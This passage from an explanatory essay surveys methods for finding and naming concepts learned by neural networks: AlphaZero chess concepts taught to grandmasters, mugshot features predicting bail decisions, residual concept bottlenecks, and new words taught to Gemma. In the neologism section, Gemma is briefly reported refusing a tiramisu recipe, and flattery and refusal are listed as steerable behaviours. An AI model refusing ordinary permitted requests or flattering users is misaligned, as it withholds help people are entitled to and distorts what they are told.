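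Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched two of the later layers for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction v that was more strongly present in the preferred one:

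v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the worse continuation. Many directions that meet this condition represent something well known or something that matters in only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

1. **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
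2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild v from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games, and then from the same number of main directions in grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed a further 27.1%.

A direction that passes the second filter is unusual in AlphaZero's representations of a sample of human games, but a chess player might still be able to describe it.

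Four grandmasters then studied three or four concepts each. They first solved four positions per concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions, and finally solved new positions. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
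| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because results this mixed with that average imply a standard error of about 0.3. If so, the gain is less certain than the paper suggests, though chance alone would still rarely produce it.

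More seriously, the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising moves, a grandmaster might start looking for surprising moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think grandmasters are less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. They did run a control with the early version of AlphaZero, by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have taught a second group of grandmasters with random positions too.

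In one example of a concept taught to grandmasters, White's natural move is to bring a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four positions before the lesson and two of four afterwards. A longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a failure. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position about giving up a pawn to gain space, but after the lesson rejected its move in another position illustrating the same concept.

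The researchers had trouble putting the bishop concept into words. They describe it as using tactical weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, which fits much good chess, and they warn that their explanations may not capture the concept fully. If the grandmasters did learn it, then people can recognise a concept without having a word for it. The study provides less evidence about intervention. According to the preprint, strengthening a concept's direction inside AlphaZero helped it solve matching puzzles, but the concepts in that test already had names.

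### Asking people what changed

Chess grandmasters can learn from a few examples because they know their subject so well. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) instead asked ordinary people to name what a network had found. It studied North Carolina judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. A network that saw only the defendant's mugshot predicted these decisions surprisingly well. The share of defendants jailed differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of its predictions. Known features, including age, gender, race, skin colour and how trustworthy a face looks, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the predictions.

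To find out what else the network used, they proceeded as follows.

1. They altered a mugshot to make pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible, except that the network predicted jail more strongly for one than for the other.
2. Participants guessed which face had the higher prediction. They received feedback, and money for correct answers.
3. The participants described the difference in their own words.
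4. Other people rated real mugshots for the feature that the participants had described, to check whether it matched the network's predictions.
5. The researchers made new pairs that did not differ in this feature, and started again.

Participants' accuracy began only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing and rose to nearly 70%. Many of them, over 30% according to a Bocconi University news item, then said that one of the faces looked better groomed. In the second round, participants noticed that some faces were wider and puffier, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

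Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. The share jailed was 5.5 points lower in the best-groomed quarter of defendants than in the worst-groomed, and 7 points lower in the heaviest-faced quarter than in the least heavy-faced. Both gaps are larger than the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The two features also explain much more of the network's predictions than any known feature except gender. But much of the signal still has no name. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that grooming accounts for only a fraction of what the network picked up, and they expect many more features to be found. The gap between the top and bottom quarters of the network's predictions is 20.4 points, far larger than the gap for either named feature, though these gaps can't simply be added or subtracted to calculate how much remains unnamed.

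These names do well on all three tests. People can recognise the features in real photographs, and their ratings help predict what both the network and the judges will do. In a further experiment, participants acted as judges and saw mugshots that the researchers had altered at random. They were more likely to jail a defendant whose face had been made less groomed or less heavy, though the experiment doesn't settle what influences real judges. The researchers also avoided naming the features themselves, because anyone who stares at two faces for long enough can read something into them.

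However, "well-groomed" is an ordinary English word that nobody had thought to put on the list, like the missing "scales" in the reptile example. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their method cannot produce a concept people don't yet understand, because people have to supply the names. The method could still help with X-rays, which they mention as a possible use. Pairs of generated knee X-rays that differ only in predicted pain might show radiologists what to look for.

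### Matching leftover directions to existing words

Paying participants for every new name is slow. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the search for image models built on CLIP. They begin with a bottleneck that uses a list of ordinary words, and add a few unnamed directions that training can adjust freely. These learn whatever helps the classifier and is missing from the words. The method then replaces the unnamed directions one at a time with new ones that training pulls towards a large bank of nouns and adjectives. Each new direction minimises

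answer error + α · (1 − average similarity to the closest words in the bank)

where α sets how strongly the words attract it. Pulling towards the five closest words worked best. The next table gives the accuracy with the original words, the accuracy after the search, and that of a linear probe.

| Dataset | Original words | After the search | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
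| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 49.2% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% |

On average, the search recovered 12 of the 19 missing points. The results don't show the accuracy gain per added word, because they never give scores before and after the search together with the number of words added. On CIFAR-10, a model with 237 original concepts and 10 new ones came within 0.6 points of the linear probe, and on CIFAR-100, one with 372 original concepts and 15 new ones came within about 2 points. When Shang and colleagues added unnamed directions to a label-free bottleneck on CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped improving at around 15 directions.

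The method helped least with birds, recovering only 2.6 of the 12.3 missing points. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words cannot capture the subtle differences between similar species, and that a specialised word bank would help. Ornithologists probably have words for many of these differences, but if no word exists for a feature, the method can only give it the name of something similar.

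The name given to a discovered concept may be wrong even if the concept improves accuracy. One such concept, "nectar", helped a model tell honeybees from dragonflies. Shang and colleagues explain that bees gather nectar from flowers. But nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the direction may well respond to the flowers themselves, or to bright petals behind an insect. Readers might not question the name because it is memorable and makes a good story. Testing the direction on photographs of a bee on bare wood and a dragonfly on a flower would show what it detects. Another test would be to replace the learned direction with CLIP's own direction for the word "nectar". If accuracy then fell, the learned direction must have carried information that the word's direction does not. Guide Labs' labels for Steerling's unknown concepts need similar checks, since they come from the words that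 each concept promotes.

### Teaching a model a new word

People can invent a new word when the nearest existing one is misleading. Hewitt and colleagues argue that understanding AI requires neologisms, new words for concepts that existing words do not capture. A new word saves people from repeating a long description, and they can combine it with other words, as with "house" in "houseboat". It also carries fewer false associations. When researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it works like human sentiment. A new word would remind people that the two might differ.

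Hewitt and colleagues disagree with people who expect larger models to think more like humans and make new words unnecessary. They argue that the gap will widen, because a superhuman system can by definition do things that people don't know how to do. But greater ability doesn't always require new concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that it could also come from sheer computing power or new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge. The bishop move to g5 could be an example of such reasoning, since players already know how to provoke a weakness and the unusual part is how AlphaZero follows it up.

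Hewitt and colleagues teach a language model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and giving it its own list of numbers. They put the word into prompts and pair each prompt with one answer that shows the concept and another that doesn't. Training makes the first answer more likely by changing only the new word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

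They tried this on Google's Gemma. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as at least 600 words. Gemma never met these limits with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. Another word asked for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of hitting a randomly chosen number was only about 20%. Guessing at random would give

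1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69%

after just ten guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

Length and variety already have names, so these experiments show that people can explain a familiar concept to a model more precisely. A third experiment tested whether a new word could capture a concept from the model. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the word was trained on what set the high-scoring answers apart. Answers scored 3.8 on average when the prompt asked for them to be "extremely" this new kind of good, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. For a tiramisu recipe, the first kind of prompt produced rich, effusive language and the second produced a refusal. People can learn something about what Gemma rates highly from this, but mostly by reading the answers, since the word itself is only a list of numbers.

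### When a model explains its new word

A model can also describe a learned word in ordinary language, although nobody has trained it on a definition. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a small Gemma model for synonyms and longer descriptions of seven learned words. They checked each answer by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and seeing whether the model behaved in the same way. The table gives the effect as

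(score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

so 0% means that nothing changed and 100% means that the answers matched the training examples.

| Concept | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
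| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked almost as well as the learned words, which suggests that a sentence or two of English is often enough to control the model. Single words did much worse. But all seven concepts were already easy to describe, so these results do not show that a model could describe a feature that people have no description for.

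Some of the synonyms steered the model but made little sense to people. In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that it had learned from one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though a person would not guess that "lack" means "brief". The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

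Many of the other odd synonyms may have a simpler source. Each new word began training with the numbers of an existing word, "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four. Gemma's synonyms for the word for short answers included "exact" and "precise", and those for the word about using "like" included "lone" and "solitary". These resemble the starting words more than the concepts. Some of them affected the answers, so they are not meaningless to the model, but they may reflect the starting word more than the meaning the new word acquired. Repeating the training from several starting words would show which synonyms persist.

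A description can also work well but be inaccurate. The one for wrong answers had a stronger effect than the training examples (127%). Its instructions were to be enthusiastic and confused or brief and unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. Those replies are wrong, but so is a fluent answer that gives a false date, which a reader wouldn't expect from this description. The check rewards any text that raises the score for wrongness. The reconstruction score for translated activations has a similar weakness, since a false statement can help to rebuild an activation.

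The hardest concept in the study comes closest to an unnamed feature. Its new word was used to request answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual answer. This property has an exact numerical definition but no everyday word. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word apparently meant "short" in part, because 63% of the answers were also short. A person can use the word to get such answers without being able to tell, from reading two answers, which one Gemini would assign the higher probability.

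### Too many features, or too fine

Even a perfect naming method would not be worth applying to every feature. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for neologisms, note that successful words leave out detail so that people can use them often. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, but a network can use thousands of features that specific, each improving its predictions slightly. Naming them all would create more words than anyone could learn. Testing them would also be difficult, since the chess study needed four of the world's best players to test 13 concepts, and Steerling has more than 100,000 unlabelled ones.

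A small vocabulary could in theory carry a lot of information. Shang and colleagues point out that yes-or-no concepts can distinguish n classes if there are at least log₂ n of them. For the 200 bird species in CUB, that is

log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6

so eight concepts would be enough. But each of them would have to divide the species in just the right way, and a question such as "is it one of these 100 species?" helps only someone who already knows the answer. People need concepts that they can see in the picture, and these usually overlap and leave some species together.

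If a feature is too fine to see, people can name a measurement of it. Doctors use blood tests for substances they cannot see, and they could use the knee network's prediction in the same way, under a name such as "X-ray pain score". They could learn which scores go with severe pain and whether surgery helps patients with high scores. But they would depend on the network to detect the feature, and could not tell by looking at the knee when the network was responding to something else.
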